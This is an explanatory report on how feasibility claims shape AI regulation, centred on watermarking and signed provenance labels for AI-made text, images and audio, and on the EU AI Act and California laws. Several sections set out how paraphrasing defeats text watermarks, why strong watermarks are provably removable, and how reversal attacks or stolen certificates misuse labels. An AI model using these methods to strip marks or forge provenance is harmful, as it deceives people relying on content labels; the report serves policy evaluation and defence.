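# Overstated claims of technical feasibility in AI regulation, and how to audit them

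## What does it mean to say that a safety technique is technically feasible?

In AI regulation, a feasibility claim is a statement to rule-makers that a technique can or cannot do what a rule would require. Many duties in AI law make sense only if some tool works, such as a hidden watermark in a generated image, a scanner that recognises abuse material in messages, or a camera check that estimates a user's age. Few legislators can test such tools themselves, so they rely on what companies, researchers, campaigners and officials tell them. Those accounts can be wrong in either direction. A vendor may overstate what a detector can do, and a company facing a costly duty may call a hard engineering problem impossible.

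A law can also imply a feasibility claim without stating it. In February 2026 the Indian government amended its rules for online platforms. Large social media platforms must now ask users to declare whether an upload is AI-generated, and must deploy "appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to verify the answer, according to the law firm JSA (2026). That duty presupposes a tool that can recognise AI-made material when the uploader has lied or made a mistake. It also presupposes that platforms can get the tool running within ten days, since the government published the amendments on 10 February and they took effect on 20 February, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. Yet Mondaq's *India's New Deepfake Regulation* points out that the rules contain no performance benchmark or acceptable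 error rate for detection, and leave it unclear how platforms should verify declarations. The amendments also tightened an older duty to "endeavour to deploy" automated tools, and platforms must now deploy them, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*.

This also happens outside India. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the main policy instruments for controlling AI through the chips it runs on, and lists the technical assumptions each makes without demonstrating them. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines policies built on system instructions, the standing text given to a model to guide its behaviour. Those policies assume that people can use the instructions to infer a developer's intent and predict the model's behaviour. Neither assumption held reliably, and the paper warns of a "false sense of control" among policymakers.

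### Five things that "feasible" can mean

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, defines technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus technical and engineering solutions" for carrying out a regulatory proposal. A proposal can fail this test because the technology does not exist, because its goal (fairness, for instance) has conflicting technical definitions, or because the available methods work only by compromising something else the law values. Guha and colleagues argue that a duty to explain every AI decision fails in all three ways.

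The definition is useful, but it doesn't say what the experts would have to agree on. A technique is *possible in principle* if nothing in mathematics or physics rules it out. It is *shown in a laboratory* if researchers have made it work on material they chose, under conditions they controlled. It is *reliable at scale* if its errors stay tolerable across everything that real users send. It is *robust* if it survives both ordinary changes to its input and deliberate attempts to defeat it. It is *affordable for everyone the rule covers* only if even the smallest firm or volunteer project covered can afford to run it. India's drafters eased the problem of affordability by limiting the verification duty to platforms with more than 5 million registered users in the country, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

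Each of these five needs its own kind of evidence. An argument on paper can establish possibility in principle, and one good experiment can establish a laboratory result. Showing reliability requires a trial on a representative sample, showing robustness requires testing by skilled attackers, and showing affordability requires cost figures from firms of different sizes. The five are not successive stages, since a technique can be affordable and reliable but fail when somebody tries to break it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, describes methods that let evaluators give higher-confidence assurances of safety, but that depend on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice. It also notes that current algorithms for machine unlearning, meant to remove harmful capabilities from a trained model, can lack robustness and damage other capabilities. For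 safeguards in general, it finds limited evidence of how well they work across the varied uses people make of AI, which is what a legislature most needs to know.

Misunderstandings arise when a speaker means one of the five senses of feasibility and the listener hears another. Workado, an American company, advertised its detector for AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, hardly better than a coin toss. Workado had said that it developed the tool on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had trained it only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The complaint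 does not establish that the 98 percent figure held even for academic prose. At best, such a figure describes performance on the kind of text a tool was tuned for, but a buyer with a blog post to check takes it as a promise about blog posts, and a legislator would too. Workado settled, and the FTC has since finalised an order forbidding it to advertise accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

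Negative claims shift in meaning too. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2023), a policy brief that preceded the law review article, says that watermarking requirements "may not be technically feasible yet" for text. This could be read to mean that nobody knew how to watermark text. The later article states more exactly that experts disputed whether anyone could do it *reliably*. "It cannot be done" may mean that a technique is theoretically impossible, that it breaks under attack, or only that it costs more than the speaker wants to pay, and these call for very different laws. If a technique is theoretically impossible, no deadline will help. If the obstacle is money, a legislature can exempt small firms. It can also choose a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that current technology does not meet so that industry has to develop technology that does.

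### Error rates, base rates and adversaries

Most of these tools sort items into two groups and can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or human-made items that a tool wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of the items it is meant to catch that it misses. What these rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the items checked that the tool is meant to catch.

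Suppose that people send 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive, and that a tool catches 99% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 99 of the 100 and misses one. The innocent messages number 999,900, and 1% of those is 9,999. The tool therefore raises 10,098 flags, and 99 of them are right, which is just under 1%. In general, with base rate *b*, false negative rate *m* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

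*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When abusive messages are rare and the tool misses few of them, the ratio of correct to incorrect flags is close to *b*/*f*, which here is one to a hundred. Catching every abusive message would hardly change that ratio. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to reduce the false positive rate from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. If half of all messages were abusive, 99% of the same tool's flags would be correct.

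A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The tool in the example classifies 990,000 of the million messages correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 99% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would classify 999,900 correctly, making it 99.99% accurate.

The tool might still be useful if the next step is a brief look by a trained reviewer, since it has cut a million messages to about ten thousand and kept nearly all the abusive ones. The same error rate is alarming if the next step is a report to the police or a closed account. Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on what happens under the law after a message is flagged, so a feasibility claim that leaves this out is incomplete.

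Error rates also don't account for people who try to cause errors. That requires a threat model, a description of who might try to defeat a technique, and with what skill, access and money. A fraudster with free software may be able to remove a label that would remain after a careless user cropped the picture. The regulated company also belongs in the threat model. When the United States used a performance threshold to ban exports of its most powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below it. Guha and colleagues call this "threshold cat and mouse" and expect similar behaviour if a law ties duties to benchmark scores, since a developer could alter a model so that it fails the test while keeping its abilities.

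### Whether the state can do its part

Even if a technique passes every test above, the law can still fail if nobody can check compliance. Guha and colleagues use "institutional feasibility" to mean the government's capacity to develop a rule and carry it out. They assess the technical and institutional feasibility of the four most common proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

A duty to disclose information about a system is feasible only if the information exists, and some of it may not. Federal guidelines ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, but the article doubts that developers can know them. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is interpretable, and explaining each of millions of daily predictions could cost too much. Disclosure is also less inexpensive for an agency than it looks, because the agency needs expertise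 to check whether the disclosures are true, even though the company produces them.

Registration requires developers to give the government information about qualifying models, but it is hard to define which models qualify. Proposals often use a model's size, or the computation spent on training it, as a stand-in for danger. But better algorithms let small models do what large ones did before, and a developer can add abilities after registration. Enforcement is also a weak point. Sponsors of clinical trials must by law record results in a federal database, yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to impose penalties.

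Licensing has these problems and a harder one, because the regulator must set a standard before anyone knows what people will use the model for. Engineers can design crash tests because they know what crashes look like, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test. The regulator must also decide whether each substantial update needs a new licence. Licensing is easier when the use is narrow. By August 2024, for example, the Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI.

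Auditors also need a defined standard to audit against. New York City required bias audits of hiring software, then postponed enforcement twice while employers and others asked what the audits had to contain. Standards bodies could supply the missing definitions, but it would take them a long time. For example, American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but ten-finger collection at all visa posts and airports didn't start until 2008.

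The authors conclude that none of the four tools works as a general remedy, and they caution against heavy regulation that ignores these limits. They still recommend third-party audits under government oversight and a system for reporting harmful incidents, because both would give officials information they now lack. The authors ran no trial of any tool, so their conclusion rests on analogy with other fields and on published research, and some of the technical detail dates from the time of GPT-4. Their definition of feasibility also relies on "consensus". If a technique counts as feasible only once experts agree, a few well-funded dissenters can keep it infeasible for years. The authors set political feasibility aside, and concede that an imperfect scheme is sometimes what legislators can pass.

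### How claims reach lawmakers, and who gains

Testimony is the most visible way that assumptions about feasibility reach lawmakers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to adopt safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced systems. All three proposals rest on the assumption that someone can measure how dangerous a model is, but Guha and colleagues found no agreed method for doing so.

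Feasibility claims can also reach legislators in less obvious ways. Governments often publish an impact assessment with a bill, estimating its costs and benefits. An official who needs a figure for a tool's accuracy may take it from the vendor, which gives the figure the government's authority. Legislators may also infer that something can be done because a company has voluntarily pledged to do it. Anthropic, another AI developer, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to deploy models with the potential for catastrophic misuse, and described tests for this that it was still developing. Guha and colleagues observe that such a pledge could easily turn into a licensing regime with compulsory audits. The law would then depend on tests that were unfinished when the company made the pledge.

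Lobbyists also make claims about feasibility, in letters and meetings. Guha and colleagues report that the number of organisations lobbying on AI in the United States rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. They see a danger in legislators relying on industry experts when only a few self-interested companies know what the risks are. A lobbyist can claim in a letter that a duty is unworkable without attaching a test, and the recipient may have nobody on staff who could ask for one.

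The vendor of a safety technique has the most obvious interest in claiming that it works. The claim also suits a company that hopes a voluntary tool will forestall a stricter law, and an established firm that can meet a demanding standard when its rivals cannot. Guha and colleagues note that some of the companies in favour of licensing might benefit from it in this way. Politicians gain as well, since a tool that protects children and leaves privacy intact would spare them a choice between the two. Claiming that a technique cannot work saves a regulated company the cost of compliance and may keep its systems closed to inspection. The same claim helps campaigners who oppose a measure on principle, because if people accept that the measure is impossible, the campaigners don't have to show that it is undesirable. These interests don't make a claim false, and an interested party is often the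 only one with the data, so the sensible response is to ask for it.

### Tracing a claim into a law

A fair comparison of cases needs the same four entries for each: what people claimed, what the evidence showed at the time, what it shows now, and how firmly the claim's influence on the law can be traced. The claim should be quoted and dated, so that "possible" does not become "reliable" when others repeat it. Where nobody made the claim explicitly, as in India, the entry is the assumption without which the legal duty would be pointless. Old and new evidence have to be recorded separately because both techniques and attackers improve. A legislator who followed the best evidence of 2023 was not careless if a better experiment overturned it in 2026.

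Influence is the hardest entry to fill in, and the evidence for it comes in three grades. The strongest is a claim *cited in the official record* as a reason for the law, in a committee report, a recital or an impact assessment. Even then, the drafters may have decided on other grounds and added the citation afterwards. In the middle grade, the *text changed after the claim was made*, in the direction the speaker wanted, but no official document gives the claim as the reason. In the weakest grade, the claim and the law *only coincide in time*. For example, Altman asked for licensing in May 2023. In July, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to license dominant platforms, and in September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with licences for advanced models. Academics had been proposing licences before Altman spoke, so we can't tell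 from the timing whether his testimony influenced anyone.

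## How well do watermarks and signed labels identify AI-made content?

Laws that require labels on AI-made content depend mostly on two techniques. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content that a matching detector can find. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file. It is hard to forge but easily lost. Both techniques need the cooperation of whoever runs the AI model, unlike forensic detectors, which try to recognise unmarked AI-made content. In its developer's own tests, the best image watermark survives nearly all ordinary editing. Text watermarks are much weaker, especially in short or reworded passages.

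### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to bias that draw, and later researchers often use their scheme as a point of comparison. It has four steps:

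1. Software combines a secret key with the token just written and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" part and the rest. A different preceding token gives a different split.
2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model draws its next token as usual. Where many words would do, the bonus often tips the choice towards a green one. Where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model still picks it.
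4. The detector, which has the key but needs neither the model nor the user's prompt, repeats the split at each position and counts the green tokens.

The detector then compares its count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the length of the text in tokens, and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. Text written without the key would contain about *γT* green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that chance count, so *z* measures how many standard deviations *g* lies above *γT*.

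With *γ* = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A marked text of the same length with 140 green tokens has a score of *z* = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at *z* = 4, which is just over 128 green tokens here. Unmarked text should exceed it only about 3 times in 100,000. If somebody rewords the marked text without changing its length, and the number of green tokens drops to 112, the score falls to *z* = 12/7.07 ≈ 1.7. Unmarked text scores that high about one time in 22, which is too often for the score to identify marked text reliably.

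A longer text can make up for this, because *z* grows with the square root of the length if the green share stays the same. At the reworded text's 56% green share, *z* reaches 4 after about 1,100 tokens, compared with 100 tokens at the original 70%. A claim that a text watermark "works" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the text length.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 unedited, model-written continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, and the detector recognised 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were texts where the model had few likely next words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text. Computer code can cause the same problem. The model in this test was small, and Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger or more advanced models tend to vary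 less in their choice of next word. That leaves less room for a watermark, so the 98.4% may not hold for the models people use now.

The false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is also a theoretical figure. It is calculated as if each token of human text were an independent coin toss, but people repeat themselves, and a name that happens to be green counts again every time it appears. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer's team proposed counting each repeated phrase only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's real false positive rate was consistently higher than its theoretical one. In theory, a million human-written texts would produce about 30 false accusations, but the real number could be considerably higher.

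### How often text watermarks survive rewriting

The most favourable evidence comes from the scheme's inventors. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) had language models and human volunteers reword marked texts. They report many results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was above 0.999 before any rewording. After a language model had reworded the text, it was still above 0.85 for 200 tokens and above 0.9 for 600. It was above 0.95 when 150 marked tokens were inside a human-written passage of 600. The volunteers, who were explicitly trying to remove the mark, weakened it more than the language models did, but the detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

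An AUC of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds because it averages the detector's performance over every possible threshold, including lax ones that would flag many innocent writers. A university checking essays needs a strict threshold, at which the detector catches fewer of the reworded texts.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is, as far as its developers know, the first text watermark used at scale. It replaces the bonus for green tokens with a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model and pairs them off, and random scores that depend on the key decide each match. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text score higher than expected by chance. Before adopting it for the Gemini chatbot, Dathathri and colleagues ran a live trial on about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not. The share of approving user ratings differed by 0.01% between the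 two groups, and the share of disapproving ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller model, watermarking slowed text generation by 0.57%.

The trial is good evidence that a large company can mark text for millions of people cheaply and without making the answers worse. It did not measure how many of the 20 million responses a detector could later recognise, so it provides no evidence about detection, though the figure is easy to misquote as a detection result. The developers themselves write that editing and paraphrasing weaken the mark, and that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which anyone can run.

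There have been two independent tests of detection, both using an open-source version of SynthID-Text rather than Google's production system. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated watermarked answers to five prompts, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten altered versions. This shows that the watermark can fail under everyday rewriting, but five prompts are too few to show how often. Even if half of all watermarked texts survived paraphrasing, all four detected originals would lose their watermarks one time in sixteen. The published scores cover only text that began with a watermark, so they give no false positive rate. Nemecek and colleagues present the test as an illustration, and it should not be treated as stronger evidence than that.

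Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether watermark evidence would stand up in court. They tested the green-list scheme, a variant called Unigram whose split of the vocabulary never changes, and SynthID-Text. For each scheme, they generated 30 marked texts from 15 prompts and had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly, keeping only versions close in meaning to the original. They also ran the detectors on paraphrased human-written texts as controls.

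| Method | Marked texts recognised before any edit | Paraphrases of recognised texts in which the mark survived | Unmarked controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 9 of 30 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 1 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

The first column shows that the detectors missed 70% to 83% of unaltered texts, probably mostly because the texts were only 50 tokens long, or a couple of sentences. By the formula above with *γ* = 0.5, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach *z* = 4. The survival figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the 100 paraphrases for the green-list scheme all derive from the nine texts that the detector originally recognised, so they are not 100 separate trials.

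A larger 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, which Tamim and Khan cite, helps separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting. SynthID-Text's detection rate was 99.8% on clean text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After a single rewording by ChatGPT, all ten methods tested fell below 30%. Detection can be excellent on clean text if the passage is long enough, but rewriting destroys most watermarks at the strict thresholds that matter.

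That is a serious problem for a court, because American federal judges ask, among other things, whether a scientific method has a known error rate, and the error rate of these detectors depends on the length of the text, the model that wrote it and what happened to it afterwards. In Tamim and Khan's test, moving SynthID-Text's threshold by 10% in either direction flipped 93.6% of its verdicts. They conclude that none of the three methods fully meets more than two of the five criteria that the judges use. Their own scorecard also shows how an audit can overrate a method. It gave Unigram 40 points out of 60 and the grade "conditionally forensic ready", although Unigram's detector had missed 25 of 30 untouched texts.

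### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better engineering could improve these numbers, but there is a limit to how far. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

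- The attacker can judge how good any output is as a response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead from the marked output to practically any other good one.

The proof relies on the detector having a low false positive rate. If it rarely flags unwatermarked content, only a small share of the good answers to a prompt can count as marked under any given key. A long series of random changes that preserve quality leads to an answer chosen independently of the key, so the detector will flag it about as rarely as it flags unwatermarked content. With a false positive rate of ε, the attacker's chance of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 − ε. The attacker doesn't need the key, the details of the scheme or a model as powerful as the one that produced the content.

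In defense of their assumptions, Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is no harder than writing one, so improvements in AI will help the attacker more than the defender. Some prompts have only one right answer, so an attacker can't make harmless changes to it, but it can't carry a watermark either. The assumption about random changes is harder to check. The attacker's effort depends on how long the changes take to move through the whole range of good answers, and the theorem sets no upper limit on that time for real content. In experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues defeated three text schemes. For the green-list scheme, the average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6, while GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals only slightly. They also defeated two image schemes, but call those results preliminary.

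The theorem also assumes an easier task than some real deceivers face, because the attacker's new output must be as good as the original but can differ in meaning. It therefore applies better to a student who needs any decent essay than to a fraudster who needs one exact document.

The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which still have uses. Zhang and colleagues mention keeping AI-written text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making it more expensive or inconvenient to cheat or produce misinformation. Of the five senses of "feasible", their result concerns only robustness, and only against a determined attacker. It doesn't address whether a mark will survive a careless user cropping a picture. Anyone who cites the theorem to a legislature as proof that watermarking is impossible is overstating it, and a vendor who calls a mark permanent is also overstating.

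### Watermarks in images and sound

Images, unlike text, have no vocabulary to split, so image watermarks usually rely on a neural network called an encoder, which makes changes too slight to see. A matching decoder recognises the pattern later. Audio watermarks work the same way, with changes too slight to hear. The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits such as an identifying number. Developers have to trade off invisibility, robustness and payload size.

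*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarking system that Google uses for all its AI-generated imagery. The researchers tested a version available to partner companies by applying 30 common changes, such as compression, added noise and geometric distortion, to 10,000 photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector recognised 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72% when each change was at its most severe. In the hardest category, severe combinations of changes, it recognised 98.06%. The best competing method recognised 90.62% at random strengths and 83.37% at the most severe. Another competitor, StegaStamp, resisted noise and compression as well as any method tested, but left the most visible flaws in the images.

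These figures are far better than any for text, but they come from the developer and measure how well the watermarks survive ordinary handling, not deliberate attack. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), cites recent research in which attackers removed image and audio watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. The Google team says that perfect security is impossible and that it tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as it could.

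Google has used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames, so a company of that size can afford to watermark its output and can do it fast enough. That total doesn't measure how many of the images a detector would still recognise after they have passed through other people's phones and websites, and the published evaluation covers only changes made in the laboratory.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common marked content is. Gowal and colleagues expect that detectors will eventually check most of the content people share on the web. If one image in a thousand carried the mark, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half the flags wrong. A platform that labels images automatically would therefore need a stricter threshold or a second check.

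### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. When a camera, an editing program or an AI service produces a file, the software writes a record, called a manifest, of how the file was made. The manifest includes a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters it. The software then signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate ties that key to a named signer. Anyone can check that the signature is valid, that the certificate is on a list of trusted signers and that the hash matches the file. A forger would need a trusted signer's private key to change the record without being caught.

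The signed record, or manifest, is hard to forge, but it is easily lost because it is attached to the file rather than part of the picture. A screenshot copies the picture without the manifest. Software often strips metadata by accident, as Gowal and colleagues note, and removing it on purpose is trivial. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show whether AI made the picture, which may come from an old camera, a website that dropped the manifest, or somebody who deleted it.

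Even a valid manifest proves only that the signer made certain statements about this exact file. Whether to believe those statements depends on who the signer is and how well they protect the key. According to Young and colleagues, a data centre can protect its keys well, but a conventional offline camera can't give high confidence, because whoever holds the camera also has its keys and software. They want manufacturers to build secure hardware into cameras to address this.

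### Combining the methods, and making real media look fake

The two techniques have different weaknesses, which is the argument for linking them. An AI service can sign a manifest, keep a copy in a database, and watermark the image with the number of the database entry. If the attached manifest disappears, the watermark still leads to the copy.

Young and colleagues considered what would happen if a provider did this and also stored a fingerprint, a code that similar-looking images share. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 justify high confidence. In all 20, either the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A fingerprint alone never gives high confidence, though it can help a human investigator.

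The fraction 20 out of 60 counts types of outcome, not how often each occurs. The authors expect that for now most files will carry no usable record. Linking also has limited benefit because the hash has to match exactly. If a website removes the manifest but leaves the picture unchanged, the watermark restores full confidence. If the website also compresses or crops the picture, the watermark may survive, but the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. Reading the number in the watermark is also harder than detecting the watermark. In the Google test, the decoder read 98.07% of the individual bits correctly under the most severe changes, so a long identifier would need error correction.

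The Microsoft report analyzes possible cases and does not include a trial with real files and users. Microsoft has a stake in C2PA, but the report acknowledges that "no foolproof method for media integrity and authentication exists". It also expresses doubt that text watermarks are robust enough for many uses.

They also describe reversal attacks, which use the labels to deceive. For example, a genuine photograph might show something embarrassing to a government. If somebody makes a trivial change to it with an AI editing tool, the tool correctly records that AI modified the image. A website that shortens this record to "made with AI" then presents a real event as a fabrication, even though no signature has failed and no watermark is missing. Conversely, somebody with a stolen certificate could sign a synthetic picture as the work of a camera.

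A display that shows which part of the picture changed, ideally next to the original, helps against the attack on the genuine photograph because viewers can judge for themselves whether the edit mattered. A more durable mark would not prevent this attack, since the mark is accurate. The remedy for stolen certificates is an up-to-date list of trusted signers. Young and colleagues also recommend that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results and keep weaker signals for investigators who know how to read them. That would protect people from misleading labels, but in many cases the public would see nothing even though a detector had found a watermark.

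## How did watermarking become a legal duty, and did the law fit the technology?

Between July 2023 and September 2024, marking AI-made content went from a promise by seven American companies to a legal duty in the European Union and California. Before the EU legislated, the European Parliament's researchers had warned that watermarks were weak, but the EU's detailed technical studies came only afterwards. Both laws handle this uncertainty with a feasibility clause, which limits a duty to what the technology allows.

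### From a promise to a statute

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a fact sheet, it promised "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated", such as watermarking, and expected them to reduce fraud and deception. The more modest text that the companies agreed to covered only audio and visual content, and let them use provenance records, watermarks or both. The computer scientist Mario Fritz later pointed out in a study for the European Commission that the companies hadn't settled on a common method (Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*). Each could therefore make a mark that only its own detector would recognise.

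President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It defined watermarking, including for text, as embedding information "which is typically difficult to remove". That definition makes a claim about feasibility, which was doubtful for text. The order required the Commerce Department to report on ways to label and detect synthetic content and then write guidance, but it did not require companies to mark anything. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

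The European duty originated separately from the American promise. In June 2023, five weeks before the White House announcement, the European Parliament voted that generative AI systems should disclose that their output was AI-made. That same month Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, asked online platforms to adopt "technology to recognise such content" and label it for users. She made the request as if such technology were already available.

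The Parliament's research service was more cautious. In December 2023, the month negotiators agreed on the AI Act, it published a briefing called *Generative AI and watermarking*. The service thought companies would probably need watermarks to comply, but warned that the best existing ones had "strong technical limitations and drawbacks" in implementation, accuracy and robustness. Legislators had this warning before their final votes in 2024, and the theorem that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions was also public by then.

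The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The first sentence of Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark outputs in a form that software can read, and to make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The second requires their technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the accepted state of the art. On this wording, a company may argue that a better mark is infeasible, but it can't use the feasibility clause to excuse having no mark at all, because the clause appears only in the second sentence.

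Watermarks appear in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and not in the article itself. The recital lists them as one possible technique, along with metadata, logging and fingerprints. The article doesn't specify who decides what is feasible, or on what evidence. It exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input, but it doesn't define the limits of that exemption.

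Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, on 19 September 2024. It applies to publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that detects it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Without its final clause, this requirement would come close to demanding the strong watermark that the theorem rules out against a determined attacker. The clause keeps the duty from being impossible, but leaves unclear how much a provider must achieve.

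California's law leaves out text, where watermarks are weakest, while the EU's includes it. In October 2025, California passed an amendment, AB 853, that postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when the European duty was also due to begin. Because labels disappear easily, AB 853 also provides that from 2027 large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from content, as far as this is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer users a hidden disclosure.

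### What the EU's own studies found

Fritz's study of images and video is one of three that the Commission procured to inform a code of practice, which would give companies a practical way to comply with Article 50(2). The Commission published all three on 8 May 2026 (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026), nearly two years after the EU adopted the duty. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), by Giovanni Puccetti of Italy's National Research Council, covers text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and one at Aalto University in Finland, covers sound.

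All three are reviews of existing research, standards and industry practice. Serra and colleagues also interviewed more than a dozen specialists and sent out a questionnaire. Legislators can learn from these studies what experts believed and what others had measured, but none of the three includes a new trial on the content that companies send to real users.

Puccetti gave the most explicit account of how he judged each method. He split the legal requirements into properties that researchers measure, then rated every method on five-point scales:

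- *Effectiveness* covers how well a method separates AI-made from human text, and how much it depends on the length of the passage.
- *Robustness* covers how thoroughly researchers have tested a method, and how many words of a text of about 200 words somebody must change to weaken the mark.
- *Reliability* covers whether a method works across subjects and styles, and how hard it is for an outsider to learn the mark and forge it.
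- *Interoperability* covers whether one company's detector can recognise another company's marks.

He also rated accessibility for users and found no serious obstacle there. His ratings for the main marking methods show why he could not recommend a single one. In logging, the provider stores its outputs and compares a submitted text with them. Structural marking changes the model's weights so that all its output carries a signal, which suits open models.

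| Method | Detection performance | Editing needed to weaken it | Can an outsider forge it? | Recognition by other companies' detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Very high | A moderate share of the words | Partly, with considerable expertise | Needs private information from the provider |
| Signed metadata | Near-perfect | Any change | Not without the private key | Needs knowledge of the method, but no secrets |
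| Logging | Very high | A large share, but under half | Partly, with considerable expertise | Possible, but of little benefit |
| Structural marking | High | A moderate share of the words | Yes, after training on many samples | Possible, but of little benefit |

The most important result is the conflict between surviving edits and resisting forgery. Suppose a chatbot writes a watermarked paragraph explaining that a vaccine is safe, and somebody changes "safe" to "unsafe". A watermark that survives small edits will still be there, so the detector will attribute the false statement to the chatbot's provider. A digital signature would expose the change, since it matches only the exact original, but anyone can remove a signature by copying the words into a new document. Using both does not prevent the forgery, because the forger can discard the signature, change the word and keep the watermark.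 Puccetti concluded that some method nearly meets each requirement, but no method meets them all.

Puccetti nonetheless ended his summary by calling current techniques "effective, robust and reliable", with a few weaknesses. The evidence on rewriting does not support so favorable a judgment. His scale counts the words that an editor changes, and a language model can change most of the words in a text in seconds. Liang and colleagues' benchmark showed how often one such rewording hides the mark. Puccetti acknowledged that paraphrasing by a second AI system can destroy a mark, but a reader who looked only at the rating "resilient" would not expect the mark to fail so easily.

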